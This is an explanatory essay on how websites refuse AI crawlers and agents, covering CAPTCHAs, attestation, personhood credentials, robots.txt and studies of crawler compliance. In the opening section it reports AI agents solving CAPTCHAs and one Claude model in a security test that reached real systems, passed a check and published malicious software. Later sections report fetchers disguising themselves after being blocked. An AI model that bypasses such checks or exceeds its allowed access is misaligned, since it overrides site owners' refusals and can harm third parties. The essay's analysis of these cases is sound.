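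In July 2025, a Reddit user posted screenshots of OpenAI's ChatGPT agent passing Cloudflare's check before clicking a "Convert" button. Tom's Hardware quoted the agent's running commentary that the challenge "was successful". The OECD entry *ChatGPT Agent's Ability to Bypass CAPTCHA Raises Security Concerns* (2025) notes that the screenshots were the only evidence and that nobody had confirmed any harm. Converting a file is neither high-risk nor critical, so the agent probably broke none of the general rules.

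The Claude results in the table are firmer evidence. Sivakorn and Gottlieb tested Anthropic's coding assistant in its default configuration on 400 puzzles, and it solved 292. These puzzles came from a stored collection, so the model wasn't gaining access to anyone's site. The researchers also tried it on Google's live demonstration page, where it solved single puzzles consistently and failed only when it ran out of time.

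A time limit also delayed a more capable model in a much more serious case. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four security tests in which Claude models reached real systems because an outside partner had left the internet connected. The models had been told they were in a simulation, and they ran without the usual cyber safeguards. Schneier's *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?* (2026) quotes an account of one model going back and forth over which shape was the odd one out until the challenge expired. Capelouto's *AI agents hate CAPTCHA, too* (2026) presented the bot as stumped, but according to InternetUA's *Небезпечна помилка Anthropic* (2026), the model eventually worked faster, passed the check and registered an account, which it used to publish malicious software. Nothing in these reports suggests that the model took the CAPTCHA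 as a request to stay out.

### Vouching for devices and for people

If no task separates people from software, a site can ask a third party to vouch for the visitor. Device attestation vouches for the visitor's device. Apple's Private Access Tokens, introduced in 2022, are the best-known example. When a site requests a token, the phone uses a key locked in its hardware to prove to Apple that it is a genuine device. A separate company then signs a token in blinded form, so it can't recognise the token later, and the phone passes the token to the site. The site can check the signature but can't identify the phone.

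Such a token proves that a recognised device took part, but not that anyone was holding it. An assistant running on the device could benefit from the token just as the owner does. The scheme also excludes people whose computers are old, modified or made by a company that doesn't participate. They may still get in by solving a puzzle, as long as sites keep one as a fallback.

Critics fear that attestation, in which a manufacturer vouches for a visitor's device, lets device makers track people across the web. Under Apple's scheme, Apple knows the device but not the site, and the site knows only that the token is valid. This addresses the tracking concern as long as the companies involved don't pool their records, but manufacturers still have the power to decide which devices qualify.

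A personhood credential is evidence that its holder is a real person. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) made the main case for these credentials, and *Personhood Credentials* (2025), a later study of their design, describes three parties. An issuer checks that someone is a real person, and in some schemes scans the person's iris to make sure nobody enrols twice. The user keeps the resulting credential. A service provider, such as a social network, asks for proof of it, and the user's device responds with a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that shows it holds a valid credential without revealing which one.

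The credential shows that a real person enrolled, and if the issuer allows only one per person, it can stop a single operator from posing as thousands of people. It doesn't show that the enrolled person is at the keyboard, or that they haven't sold or lent the credential. It also excludes anyone who can't reach an issuer, lacks the required documents, or refuses an iris scan.

The privacy objection is strongest at enrolment, when the issuer examines the person and may keep a record of their body or identity documents. A zero-knowledge proof doesn't prevent this, though it can keep a website from learning who its visitor is, which is a good reply to the fear that every visit will require a name. If most sites came to require a credential, someone whom the issuer turned away would lose access to much of the web at once. Having several issuers would reduce that risk, but a person could then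 collect a credential from each, which weakens the limit of one per person.

### An agent with a person behind it

All these tests assume that every visitor is either a person or a bot. An AI assistant acting at a person's request fits neither category, and software built on that division handles it badly. In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (2026), two detectors trained to separate people from bots mistook 39.1% and 34.5% of AI agents for people. A simpler detector caught every agent, but it relied on accidental clues, such as the absence of scrolling, that an agent's makers could easily remove.

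Detectors that look for agents specifically do better. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, 2026) tested six agents, some of which got past every anti-bot system in the study. Details of their network connections, requests and browsers still distinguished all six from people and from one another, and attempts at disguise often made them easier to spot. A site that wanted to welcome agents would still have to keep out impostors. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) points out that an ordinary script can use the same tools as an agent to pass as one.

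None of this shows on whose behalf an agent is acting. The neighbour's assistant and an agent spending its week on acts of kindness may run on the same model in the same browser, in which case any test of this kind would give the same result for both. Some sites now ask bots to sign their requests, and a signature could identify the company that runs the agent, but the same company might run both.

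A CAPTCHA is an ambiguous signal of what a site's owner wants. The owner may object to all automated use or only to bulk use, and a small association worried about spam is much more likely to object only to bulk use. An agent that solves the puzzle is assuming that bulk use is the only objection. If it ticks a box labelled "I'm not a robot", it also makes a false statement, even if its task is worthwhile. It is safer for the agent to stop and hand the page to the user, who can tick the box truthfully in about 20 seconds. European privacy regulators have also considered whether a CAPTCHA counts as a refusal of data collection.

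That course fails the people who need an agent most. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that CAPTCHAs may be harder on people with disabilities, and a blind neighbour may be using an assistant because they can't solve picture puzzles. The beekeepers could serve that neighbour better by limiting how many messages the form accepts from one sender and stating beside the form that assistants may write on behalf of a named person.

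## How robots.txt works and who uses it to refuse AI

The beekeepers' robots.txt file is a few lines of text at the top level of their site. It doesn't test visitors, but a well-behaved crawler reads it before requesting anything else. Site owners now use these files to refuse AI training, but the format dates from a time when the main worry was overloaded servers.

### From a mailing list to RFC 9309

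In 1993 and 1994, some crawlers, then called robots, swamped servers with rapid requests or fetched the same files over and over. Others did harm by accessing resources such as scripts that registered votes. *A Standard for Robot Exclusion* (1994) set out a remedy that most robot authors on a mailing list had agreed on by 30 June 1994. It noted that nobody enforced the standard and that some robots might not use it. In *ANNOUNCE* (Koster, 1994), posted on 3 July, Martijn Koster wrote that most robots in operation already followed the standard or would soon.

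Websites and crawlers relied on this informal agreement for decades. Google's *Formalizing the Robots Exclusion Protocol Specification* (2019) reported that developers had interpreted the format differently because it had never become an official standard. Koster and co-authors at Google then wrote RFC 9309, which the IETF published in September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The RFC standardized how a crawler should read the file but added no way to state what a crawler may do with a page afterwards.

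### How a crawler reads the file

A robots.txt file consists of groups. Each group begins with one or more user-agent lines, which name the crawlers it applies to, followed by "allow" and "disallow" rules. Each rule gives the beginning of a path on the site.

A crawler looks for groups under its own name, ignoring capitalization, and combines them if there are several. It uses the wildcard group, marked with an asterisk, only if no group names it. If there is no wildcard group either, the crawler may fetch everything.

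The crawler compares a page's path with every rule in its group, starting from the first character. The longest matching rule applies, regardless of its order in the group. If an "allow" and a "disallow" rule are equivalent, the "allow" rule applies. If no rule matches, the crawler may fetch the page.

Suppose the beekeepers decide that GPTBot may read their advice on swarms after all, and that no crawler should bother with the rota of swarm collectors, which changes every week. The nephew who looks after the site writes:

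```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /swarms/rota/

User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /
Allow: /swarms/
```

GPTBot and ClaudeBot, which collects training data for Anthropic, should read this file as follows:

| Page | GPTBot | ClaudeBot |
|---|---|---|
| /honey-show/ | Refused by "Disallow: /" | Open, because no rule matches |
| /swarms/advice | Open, because "/swarms/" is longer than "/" | Open, because no rule matches |
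| /swarms/rota/ | Open, for the same reason | Refused by "Disallow: /swarms/rota/" |

The nephew did not intend the result in the last row. GPTBot has its own group, so it ignores the wildcard group and may read a page that is closed to every crawler he didn't name. To fix this, he has to repeat the rota rule in GPTBot's group, where it would override "/swarms/" because it is longer (13 characters to 8).

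A crawler's permissions also depend on how the server responds to a request for robots.txt. Under the standard Koster and the others wrote, a crawler may treat the whole site as open if the file is missing or the server denies access to it. A firewall that blocks a crawler from robots.txt therefore permits it to request everything else. If the server breaks down instead, the crawler must treat the whole site as closed.

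### Naming every crawler

The nephew's file places almost no restrictions on ClaudeBot, although he presumably objects to Anthropic's training as much as to OpenAI's. A robots.txt file cannot address AI crawlers as a class. A wildcard rule disallowing the whole site would also apply to search engines, so an operator who objects only to AI has to name each crawler.

Sites that block AI crawlers by name have to list more bots than there are companies, because one company may run several. OpenAI uses GPTBot to collect training data, OAI-SearchBot for its search index and ChatGPT-User for pages that its users ask about, and Anthropic has a similar set. *The Wall Street Journal joins a growing list of publishers disallowing bots* (Deck, 2026) reports that the bot analytics company Known Agents tracks more than 2,000 AI-related bots, and that most English-language news publishers restrict only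 a fraction of them. Site operators also can't name crawlers they don't know about. *AI giants promise publishers new way to block some scraping* (CNA, 2026) describes a proposal to replace the separate commands with one shared instruction.

A rule addressed to one company also has no effect on another. HasData's *AI crawler block index* (2026) ran ten queries through Google's AI Mode and found 52 of the cited sites in its own sample. More than half of those 52 blocked at least one AI crawler. Google could have cited them without breaking any rule, since a rule for GPTBot applies only to OpenAI.

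Some names in robots.txt files, called policy tokens, identify a use of the collected pages rather than a crawler. Google collects pages with its ordinary crawlers, then checks the rules under the token Google-Extended to decide whether its Gemini models may use them. Apple has a similar token called Applebot-Extended.

Policy tokens such as Google-Extended let a site refuse AI training without blocking Googlebot, which would also remove the site from Google's search results. But Google-Extended never appears in a server log and no firewall can block it, so operators have to trust Google to honor it after collecting their pages. In *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, a study of how sites and artists try to keep AI crawlers out, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2025) warn that the companies behind these tokens can change what the tokens mean at will.

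### How many sites refuse

*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) audited robots.txt files and terms of service on the sites that supply widely used training datasets. It found that restrictions rose rapidly over 2023 and 2024, and that sites restricted OpenAI's crawlers more often than other developers'. The trend is more reliable than the exact counts. Liu and colleagues estimated that the audit's software misread about 10% of robots.txt files, partly by misapplying the grouping rules, an error Longpre's team has since corrected.

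Liu and colleagues used the copies of robots.txt files in the Common Crawl archive to track 40,455 sites that stayed among the 100,000 most popular from October 2022 to October 2024. They counted only rules that named an AI crawler. Refusals surged after OpenAI announced GPTBot in August 2023, then grew slowly. Of the 2,551 largest sites, 12–14% disallowed at least one AI crawler from the entire site, compared with 8–10% of the others.

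By October 2024, 484 sites had removed their restrictions on GPTBot, contrary to the steady rise in restrictions that *Consent in Crisis* had predicted. Many belonged to publishers that had signed licensing deals with OpenAI, such as Condé Nast and Dotdash Meredith. Another 79 sites explicitly allowed GPTBot by name. A large publisher's refusal in robots.txt can therefore be an opening position in a negotiation.

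Calvano (2025), in *AI Bots and Robots.txt*, found that almost 21% of the 1,000 most popular sites had a rule for GPTBot in July 2025. Most of the 2026 counts come from companies with an interest in the subject. Andrews (2026) wrote *Four in 10 sites block AI bots with robots.txt* for Zyte, which sells web scraping. HasData and Thunderbit (2026) also sell web scraping. Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues (2026), who wrote *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO*, run a company that measures how visible businesses are in AI answers. FT Strategies, which produced *Robots.txt as strategic intent*, is a consultancy that advises publishers.

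| Source | Sample | Sites refusing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Andrews | 11,100 popular landing pages | 12.7% name an AI crawler to refuse it |
| HasData | 10,894 domains, about a tenth of them news publishers | 15% refuse at least one AI crawler |
| Thunderbit | 7,248 of the 10,000 most popular sites | 17.0% have an AI-specific rule; 20.3% refuse at least one AI crawler |
| Mehri and colleagues | 569 startup sites | 3.2% refuse at least one training crawler |
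| FT Strategies | 70 large publishers, not a representative sample | 60 restrict an AI crawler by name; 39 refuse GPTBot entirely |

The three broad samples give similar results, only modestly higher than in 2024. Zyte's headline figure of four in ten is much higher because it adds the 27.2% of sites that refuse all crawlers through a wildcard rule. Liu and colleagues found such rules on fewer than 2% of their sites, and Thunderbit's figures allow for at most about 3%. A wildcard rule also applies to search engines, which few popular sites would want to turn away, so 12.7% is the safer figure to take from Zyte.

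Whether a site refuses AI crawlers depends heavily on how it makes money. Andrews found that 64% of newspaper sites refused an AI crawler by name, while no market research site did. Publishers also distinguish between uses. In FT Strategies' sample, 23 of the 70 publishers refused GPTBot but gave OpenAI's search crawler at least some access, and all 70 left at least part of their sites open to Googlebot. A publisher can also refuse a company's crawler and still work with the company. El País, for example, refuses Perplexity's crawler although the newspaper's owner has a partnership with Perplexity, and a licensed publisher can deliver articles through a private feed instead.

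Counts of robots.txt files also miss sites that block crawlers at the server. Liu and colleagues found that 14% of the 10,000 most popular sites blocked two Anthropic crawlers this way, and only 2% of those sites also named the crawlers in robots.txt.

### Artists and their hosting companies

Large sites have staff who can edit robots.txt. To learn about people without such staff, Liu and colleagues surveyed 203 artists, two-thirds of whom called themselves professional. More than 97% wanted some way to block crawlers from their sites, but 59% had never heard of robots.txt. Of those who understood it after a short explanation, 75% said they were likely to use it.

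These artists were probably more worried about AI than most, because the researchers recruited them through artists' social and professional networks. More than half already used Glaze, a tool that alters images to protect them from AI, which Shawn Shan, a coauthor of the study, helped create. Still, only 38 had a personal site and already knew about robots.txt, and 27 of them had not used it, most often because they didn't know how.

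Many artists couldn't have used robots.txt anyway. The researchers examined 1,182 websites of artists listed by two American associations and found that more than three-quarters relied on one of eight hosting services. Of these services, only the paid version of Wix let customers edit robots.txt, and none of the artists using it had done so. Squarespace offered one setting that refused ten AI crawlers, and 17% of the artists using Squarespace had turned it on. Carbonmade refused GPTBot and Common Crawl's crawler for all its customers without asking them. Lawenda later found that default settings had the same influence in national web domains.

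Squarespace's switch came with a promise that the site "won't be scanned to train AI models", but it only changed robots.txt, which can't guarantee that. Of the artists who had just learned about robots.txt, 77% doubted that AI companies would respect it.

Liu and colleagues tested whether AI crawlers obey robots.txt on two of their own websites. One site refused all crawlers with a wildcard rule, and the other listed the AI crawlers by name. Nine AI crawlers visited unprompted between September 2024 and March 2025. Seven obeyed, including GPTBot, ClaudeBot and Common Crawl's CCBot. ByteDance's Bytespider read robots.txt but ignored it, and ChatGPT-User visited once without reading it.

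The researchers also asked AI assistants to open the two sites. The assistants built into ChatGPT and Meta's products obeyed robots.txt. Apps in ChatGPT's store relied on 23 outside services to fetch pages, and 20 of those never requested robots.txt. The artists were therefore right to distrust the smaller services but too pessimistic about the largest developers, at least on these two sites in that period.

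### Refusing everyone by default

In May 2026, Reuters, Time and Dow Jones, which publishes The Wall Street Journal, began to refuse bots by default and list exceptions. Reuters and Dow Jones do this in robots.txt, using a wildcard group that closes the whole site and a separate permission for each exception. Deck reports that The Wall Street Journal admits more than 60 bots, including search engines' crawlers and three from OpenAI, which has a licensing deal with the paper's parent company, News Corp. Digiday's *Reuters and Time adopt bot-blocking whitelists to rein in AI crawlers* reports that Time manages its bots through a service called ScalePost and admits about 70.

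This approach solves the naming problem because the wildcard rule covers crawlers the publisher has never heard of, but the publisher still has to remember every bot it wants to admit. People Inc., a magazine publisher that blocks unlisted bots at the server, broke its email syndication for about five minutes because it had forgotten that syndication services check links before publishing.

Executives at Reuters told Digiday that they want to make scraping harder. A robots.txt rule can't hinder a crawler that ignores it, but it does record the refusal. Alphonse Hardel, who leads the licensing business at Reuters, accepts that the file isn't binding and hopes it will prompt companies to ask for a deal. Reuters can also use the public list of approved bots to recognise unauthorised scraping.

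Publishers that refuse AI bots can lose readers. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) compared traffic changes at publishers that did and didn't block AI bots, and found that blocking reduced traffic at large publishers. Reuters reported no such loss after it began refusing bots by default, but it was speaking only about a month later and had chosen its exceptions after two years of monitoring bots. Few publishers have followed so far. Known Agents found that about 2% of 1,000 leading English-language publishers' sites refuse all bots by default, and many of those belong to News Corp.

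The beekeepers could do the same in a few lines, allowing Googlebot and Bing's crawler and refusing the rest. But then neighbours who use a less common search engine, or an AI assistant that obeys the file, might not find them when a swarm arrives.

### What a rule can't reach

Only someone who controls a site's robots.txt file can use it to refuse AI crawlers. The 1994 standard acknowledged that people who wrote individual documents on a server couldn't maintain the file themselves. It suggested that the administrator could combine their separate lists into one, but left the details to each site.

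A robots.txt rule also applies only to the site that hosts the file, so it doesn't protect copies of a work posted elsewhere. If the beekeepers' photograph from the honey show appears on a local newspaper's site, the newspaper's file governs that copy, and if it appears on social media, the platform's file does. Five of the 38 artists who knew about robots.txt and had their own sites told Liu and colleagues that they posted on several platforms but could change the file on only one. Even a shop or blog on a subdomain of the same site may need its own file, because crawlers look for one at the root of each subdomain.

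A new rule also has no effect on pages that a crawler has already collected. This may be what happened to the sites in CommonPool that named Common Crawl's crawler. RFC 9309 contains no instruction to discard earlier copies when the file changes, and site owners had no reason to name GPTBot before OpenAI announced it.

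## Whether crawlers obey robots.txt

Most of the large AI developers have promised to obey robots.txt. In *The Odyssey of robots.txt Governance*, Cui, Zha and colleagues found such promises for 14 of the 18 bots they associated with language models. They found no public statement for the other four, which include ByteDance's Bytespider, and they left bots whose operators openly refuse out of the count. It is hard to check whether the companies keep these promises, because the evidence comes mostly from server logs, and people who count the same log differently can reach opposite conclusions about the same crawler.

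### Counting requests in a server log

A server log normally records the time, page, visitor's network address and user agent for each request. The beekeepers' nephew can check whether GPTBot obeys his robots.txt by comparing the pages requested under that name with the rules in force when each request was made.

Researchers can learn more by changing the file and watching how crawlers respond. In a 2025 study, Kim and colleagues followed 130 self-declared bots on 36 sites over 40 days and tested them with increasingly strict robots.txt files. The bots complied less as the rules became stricter, and some kinds, including AI search crawlers, rarely fetched the file. Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*, cite the study as evidence that some crawlers respect only some directives.

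Each kind of rule needs its own calculation. Suppose a crawler makes 200 requests to the beekeepers' site in one day: four for robots.txt, 156 for pages under /swarms/ and 40 for other pages. Of these requests, 190 come at least 30 seconds after the one before. The nephew could work out its compliance with three different files like this:

| What the file asks | Requests that comply | Compliance rate |
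|---|---|---|
| Wait 30 seconds between requests | 190 that came after a long enough gap | 95% |
| Stay within /swarms/ | 156 for /swarms/ and 4 for robots.txt | 80% |
| Stay off the whole site | 4 for robots.txt | 2% |

The crawler does the same thing in all three cases, so its compliance rate would fall from 95% to 2% as the file became stricter even if its programmers had ignored robots.txt. To find out whether a rule had an effect, researchers have to compare the crawler's behaviour before and after the rule was added. If only half of its requests had gone to /swarms/ before the nephew added the rule, a rise to 80% would suggest that the rule made a difference.

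A crawl delay, which asks crawlers to wait between requests, isn't part of RFC 9309, and Google's crawlers don't support it. A crawler can therefore score badly on crawl delay without breaking the standard. When a robots.txt file disallows the whole site, a crawler that reads the file once and leaves scores 100%, but so does a program that only collects robots.txt files.

A crawler may also have a perfect record because it never had a reason to request a closed page. GPTBot could visit the beekeepers' site a hundred times without requesting the swarm rota, because no page it had read linked there. The nephew couldn't tell from those visits what GPTBot would do if it found the link.

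A crawler that obeys robots.txt can also look as if it ignores it. Crawlers may keep a copy of the file instead of fetching it before every page, although under the standard they should not use a copy for more than 24 hours. If the nephew disallows the honey show pages in robots.txt at noon, a crawler that fetched the file at eleven may keep requesting them until the next morning while still obeying its copy. Large crawlers also run on many machines, and one machine may fetch the file and pass the rules to the rest. A log sorted by network address can then show thousands of page requests from addresses that never requested robots.txt.

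All these calculations take the user agent at face value, so they count every request made under a bot's name as that bot's. An impostor that scrapes closed pages under GPTBot's name makes OpenAI look less compliant than it is, while a company can look more compliant by sending some of its requests under an ordinary browser's name.

A site owner can hardly write a robots.txt rule for a crawler whose name is undocumented. When Cui and colleagues used the Deep Research feature of Google's Gemini, a bot called "Google" visited their test server, but Google's documentation listed no bot of that name.

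### One crawler, two compliance rates

People who agree on which requests broke the rules can still disagree about the compliance rate. Suppose a crawler visits the websites of ten beekeeping associations, which all bar it from their members' pages. In a month it makes 10,000 requests, including 200 for members' pages on five of the sites. It complied in 98% of its requests, but on only 50% of the sites. The crawler's operator would presumably quote the first figure, and the five associations the second.

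TollBit, a company that sells a paywall for bots, has published figures for both requests and sites. TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* (2025) put the share of AI bot requests that bypassed robots.txt at 13.26% in the second quarter of 2025, up from about 3.3%. Relevant Audience's *TollBit finds 15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached URLs* gives shares of sites for the first half of 2026. For example, ChatGPT-User visited about half of the European sites that named it in their robots.txt files. Comparing 13% with 50% can't show whether compliance got worse between the two reports, though it may well have, because the earlier figure covers requests by all AI bots and the later one covers sites visited by a single user-triggered fetcher.

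Compliance also depends on the kind of page. Media Operator's *Publishers Tackle AI Scraping* reports measurements by Miso.AI, a start-up that makes AI search tools and monitors whether AI companies comply with publishers' robots.txt files. Miso.AI put Perplexity's violation rate at 15% to 20% for articles and 65% to 77% for news on homepages. One possible reason is that homepages change by the hour, so an answer engine needs fresh copies, while a copy of an article stays useful for longer. An average of the two rates would depend mainly on the share of homepages in the sample.

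Companies that sell services to publishers tend to publish figures that favour their product. Known Agents, a bot analytics company, maintains in its *Publisher Robots.txt Leaderboard* that the vast majority of AI companies' own data scrapers obey robots.txt, and it accuses bot-blocking vendors of "selective framing". Known Agents offers robots.txt files that update automatically, which would be of little use if bots ignored them. TollBit, which sells a paywall, has the opposite incentive, because publishers have more reason to buy one if robots.txt fails.

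The two companies may both be right. Known Agents describes bots and TollBit describes requests, and one busy crawler can account for most of the violations while dozens of others comply. Known Agents' claim fits the small test by Liu and colleagues, in which seven of nine AI crawlers obeyed. But the claim covers crawlers that collect data, while much of TollBit's later evidence concerns programs that fetch pages when a user asks.

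### How to read ScalePost's 0.15%

A much smaller figure, 0.15%, began to circulate in November 2026. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary*, reports that this was the share of requests for robots.txt among about a billion requests that crawlers run by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI made to more than 50 publisher properties in 30 days. The figure comes from ScalePost, which manages bots for Time and so also has a commercial interest in how well publishers think robots.txt works.

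A crawler can use one recent copy of robots.txt for any number of pages on the same site, so the 0.15% figure doesn't necessarily mean that the crawlers almost never check the rules.

A share of 0.15% of a billion requests is still 1.5 million requests for robots.txt in the month, or 50,000 a day. Spread evenly over 50 properties and four companies, that would be 250 requests a day by each company for each property's file. If one fetch a day is enough, the companies needed only 6,000 requests in the month, or 0.0006% of the traffic.

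This doesn't prove that they complied either. The average may hide large differences between companies, or between one company's crawlers, since one might have made nearly all the requests for robots.txt and another none. A large publisher may also have dozens of subdomains, each with its own file, so crawlers might need to make far more than 6,000 checks.

More importantly, the share of a crawler's requests that are for robots.txt doesn't show whether it obeys the file, because a crawler can read a rule and then break it. On 28 March 2025, Cui and colleagues' test server logged ChatGPT-User requesting robots.txt and, within the same second, a page that the file barred it from fetching. Half of the requests in that short log were for robots.txt, more than 300 times ScalePost's share. A crawler that fetched the file once a day and then requested 100,000 permitted pages would have a share of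 only 0.001% while obeying every rule.

Judging compliance from ScalePost's data would require knowing which of the billion requests were for pages that robots.txt closed to those crawlers. Some of the publishers may have agreed to a high volume of requests by licensing their articles to these companies or deliberately allowing the companies' search crawlers.

### Cloudflare's test of Perplexity

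The best-known accusation against a single company came in August 2025 from Cloudflare, which sells bot management and had launched a campaign about a month earlier to give publishers more control over AI crawlers. In *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives*, Corral, Singhal and colleagues describe complaints from customers who had refused Perplexity in robots.txt and used a firewall to block its two declared programs, PerplexityBot and Perplexity-User. The customers said that Perplexity could still access their pages.

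To test this, the Cloudflare team bought several new domains that no search engine had indexed and no public page linked to. They disallowed all bots in robots.txt and blocked Perplexity's declared bots at the firewall. When they then asked Perplexity about the domains, it answered with details from their pages.

According to Corral and colleagues, when a site blocked Perplexity's declared programs, a program with the user agent of Google Chrome on a Mac then sent requests to the site. It used network addresses outside Perplexity's published range and switched between addresses and network operators. Cloudflare identified the program using network signals and machine learning, and estimated that it made 3 to 6 million requests a day across tens of thousands of domains, compared with 20 to 25 million from Perplexity's declared fetcher. When Cloudflare also blocked the undeclared program, Perplexity's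 answers drew on other websites and became vaguer.

The same team gave ChatGPT the same test. ChatGPT-User fetched robots.txt and stopped when the file disallowed it. When the team removed that rule but showed ChatGPT-User a block page, it stopped again, and no other program tried to fetch the page afterwards. The test shows that an assistant doesn't have to work around a refusal when a user asks about a closed site. The result conflicts with the log from Cui and colleagues' server, which dates from about four months before Cloudflare's post. OpenAI may have changed the fetcher in between, or the fetcher may have behaved differently on different sites.

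Perplexity disputed Cloudflare's attribution of the traffic. PC Gamer's *Cloudflare calls out Perplexity for hiding crawling activity* reports Perplexity's claim that the 3 to 6 million daily requests came from BrowserBase, a company that runs cloud browsers for other businesses. Perplexity said it used BrowserBase only for specialised tasks and for fewer than 45,000 requests a day. It also suggested that Cloudflare "needed a clever publicity moment" and had singled out one of its own customers.

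Perplexity also defended itself on principle. Its *Agents or Bots?* (2025) contrasts the simple bots of the early web, which followed rules set by site owners, with newer AI assistants. On this view, an assistant that opens a page to answer a user's question isn't crawling. Fast Company Middle East observed that Perplexity never denied bypassing robots.txt for such requests. Perplexity argued that a site that would show a page to a person should also show it to a program acting for that person. It also said, according to iTnews' *Cloudflare and Perplexity slug it out over alleged AI bot block evasion*, that Cloudflare shouldn't decide which traffic is legitimate if it couldn't tell a helpful assistant from a malicious scraper.

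The complaint about attribution is plausible for the volume of traffic. Cloudflare's lower estimate is about 67 times the number of requests that Perplexity admits making through BrowserBase. Outsiders can't check how Cloudflare recognised the program, and traffic from many customers of one cloud browser would be easy to confuse. But the complaint doesn't explain the answers about the secret domains. Nobody could have copied those pages earlier or sold them to Perplexity, so some program must have fetched them when the questions arrived. If that program was a BrowserBase browser that Perplexity was using, then Perplexity did what Cloudflare described, but on a smaller scale than Cloudflare estimated.

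The argument from principle is stronger against the charge that Perplexity ignored robots.txt than against the charge that it disguised its fetcher. Cui and colleagues note that Perplexity's documentation said its user-triggered fetcher, Perplexity-User, would not obey robots.txt, so the test found behaviour the company had already disclosed. It is harder to defend returning under a browser's name after a firewall has blocked the declared fetcher. The site owner had recognised Perplexity and refused it, and the new name made that refusal ineffective, even if the fetcher was a cloud browser running a copy of Chrome and the name was therefore accurate.

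Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots and added the undeclared program to a rule that all its customers can use to block AI crawlers. Corral and colleagues expected Perplexity's behaviour to change as soon as they published, so their results describe only the summer of 2025.

OpenAI, which Cloudflare's post used as a good example, has since moved closer to Perplexity's position. In August, Southern (2026) reported in *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT's Fetch Bot* that ChatGPT's fetcher was reaching sites that had refused it, and that OpenAI's documentation now explained why robots.txt might not stop it.

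### Tracing a chatbot's answer back to a crawler

Cloudflare could study undeclared crawlers because a large share of web traffic passes through its servers. Seiden and colleagues, most of them at Duke University, found a way to study them without that access. They built 20 websites about invented people and companies and gave every visiting program its own version of the text. Alice might come from New York in one version and Los Angeles in another. Each site had ten such details, which the researchers call canary tokens.

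They treated each combination of user agent and network operator as a separate visitor, counted 4,042 of them, and recorded which version each one received. After two months the team asked 22 chatbots about the invented people and companies. A chatbot that placed Alice in Los Angeles presumably got its information from the program that received the Los Angeles version. To rule out lucky guesses, the researchers ignored any match based on a single detail from a single site.

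Researchers could trace the sources of 18 chatbots in March and April 2026. Ten of them returned text that websites had served to the crawlers of Google, Bing or Brave. Some of these arrangements were public, such as Anthropic's Claude using Brave's search engine. Others were not public. Perplexity and Alibaba's Qwen, for example, returned text that had been served to Googlebot. The requests for that text came from Google's own network, so they were really from Googlebot, and the chatbots had probably taken the text from search results. Reddit had accused Perplexity of taking its data that way in a 2025 lawsuit.

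Six of the 18 chatbots returned text served to visitors that identified themselves as ordinary browsers. Moonshot AI's Kimi appeared to rotate through a long list of browser names, possibly to avoid detection. A log study that counted only self-declared bots would have missed these visits, and a site owner couldn't have refused them by name in robots.txt.

Perplexity's answers in this experiment contained text served to PerplexityBot and Googlebot, but none that the researchers could trace to a disguised browser. This is consistent with Cloudflare's findings, because Cloudflare saw the disguise after a firewall had blocked the declared programs, and the Duke team's sites had no such block.

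### When a chatbot goes on quoting a closed site

Seiden and colleagues then took ten of their sites offline and used robots.txt to disallow all bots on the other ten. They questioned the chatbots again after one week and after two weeks. Twelve of the 18 chatbots kept returning text from both groups of sites.

The chatbots may have used copies stored before the sites refused crawlers, so this isn't necessarily mass disobedience. They must have had stored copies of the offline sites, because no program can fetch a page from a server that has been switched off. They probably had copies of the closed sites too, made while the rules still allowed it. Each visitor also received the same version of the text on every visit, so the details in an answer couldn't reveal whether the program had visited before or after the refusal.

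The results for Meta's Llama and Amazon's Nova are more suspicious. Neither returned anything from the offline sites in either week, but both kept returning text from the closed sites. The simplest explanation is that they had no stored copies and fetched the closed pages despite the rule. They might instead discard stored pages once a site stops responding, in which case they could have used stored copies of the closed pages. Seiden and colleagues found slightly more programs feeding the chatbots from closed sites than from offline ones, and rightly say this doesn't establish a violation by any particular crawler.

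Other chatbots did react. DuckDuckGo's Duck.ai stopped returning text from both groups and started again once the sites came back. Perplexity still returned text from the closed sites after one week but not after two, and it kept returning text from the offline sites throughout. It may have responded to the new rule after a delay, or the second round of questions may have failed to draw out text it had stored.

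The experiment used only 20 small sites, and the researchers asked their questions from one university network. None of the sites refused bots from the start, a more direct test of obedience that Seiden and colleagues leave for later work. Their experiment is closer to what most site owners experience, because most add a rule after crawlers have already visited.

### Whether models learned from closed sites

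Server logs and questions about recent pages reveal little about what models were trained on. Cui and colleagues tried to test this by looking for sentences that models had memorised. They chose news, food, fashion and other sites whose robots.txt files disallowed the bots of several AI developers, and took sentences from them that appeared almost nowhere else on the web. They gave a model one sentence and asked for the next, and counted a close match as a sign that the article was in the model's training data.

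Of 1,796 sentences, Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro closely reproduced 112 (6.2%), Claude 3 Haiku 95 (5.3%) and GPT-4o-mini 65 (3.6%). The paper reports 382 matches in total for the four commercial models tested, but its figures for the individual models add up to 305.

A bigger problem with the method is that the prompts for commercial models included words from the sentence the model was supposed to reproduce from memory, along with other words to avoid. A capable model might reconstruct the sentence from those hints without ever having seen it. Cui and colleagues got no false matches when they checked their approach on OPT, whose training data is public. But with open models like OPT they could control the choice of words directly, which is different from giving a commercial model hints in a prompt.

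Even if a model had memorized the sentences, that wouldn't show that a crawler had disobeyed robots.txt. All 1,796 sentences dated from before 10 May 2023, months before OpenAI announced GPTBot, so a developer could have copied them before any rule named its crawler. Cui and colleagues also point out that a developer might have licensed the text or bought it from a company that crawls the web and resells what it finds.

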